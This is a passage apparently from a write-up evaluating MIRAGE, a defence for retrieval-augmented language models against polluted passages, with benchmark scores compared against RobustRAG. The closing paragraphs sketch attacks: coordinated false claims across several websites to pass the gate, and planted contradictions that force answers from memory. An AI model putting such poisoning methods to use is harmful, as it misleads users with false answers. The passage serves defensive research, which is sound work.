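| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 46.6 | 75.0 | 30.9 | 71.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 | 32.7 | 72.3 |

With half of the passages polluted, every model still did better than it did from memory. When all the passages were polluted, the gate rejected the retrieved text for every question. That left the model answering from memory, so *MIRAGE*'s lead of two or three points over the no-retrieval column presumably comes from a different prompt.

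Eletter and colleagues also ran RobustRAG in these tests, with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. RobustRAG scored below the no-retrieval baseline in all 16 comparisons. On biographies with half the passages polluted, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.5 with RobustRAG and 59.0 without retrieval. Compared with no defence, RobustRAG scored lower in seven of eight cases with GPT-4o-mini but higher in all eight with Qwen3-8B.

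These results show that RobustRAG fails badly once the attacker exceeds its budget. It has no equivalent of the gate, so it keeps combining partial answers that are mostly wrong. This doesn't contradict RobustRAG's certificates, because no vote can guarantee a correct answer when ten of the 20 passages are corrupted.

*MIRAGE* has two weaknesses that don't show up in the averages. The first is that the rewriting model introduced errors one passage at a time, so the false claims rarely supported one another. An attacker could instead put the same false claim on several websites. The claims would then agree and come from different sources, which are the two conditions the gate checks. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation may appear trustworthy. The second weakness is that the method depends heavily on its check for different websites. Without it, GPT-4o-mini's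 score with all passages polluted fell from 78.0 to 57.3.

The other weakness is the fallback to memory, which does little harm in these tests because the models can already answer most of the questions that way. An attacker who plants enough contradictions could force the system to answer from memory on any subject. For a question about last week's news, that would remove the only source of the right answer.
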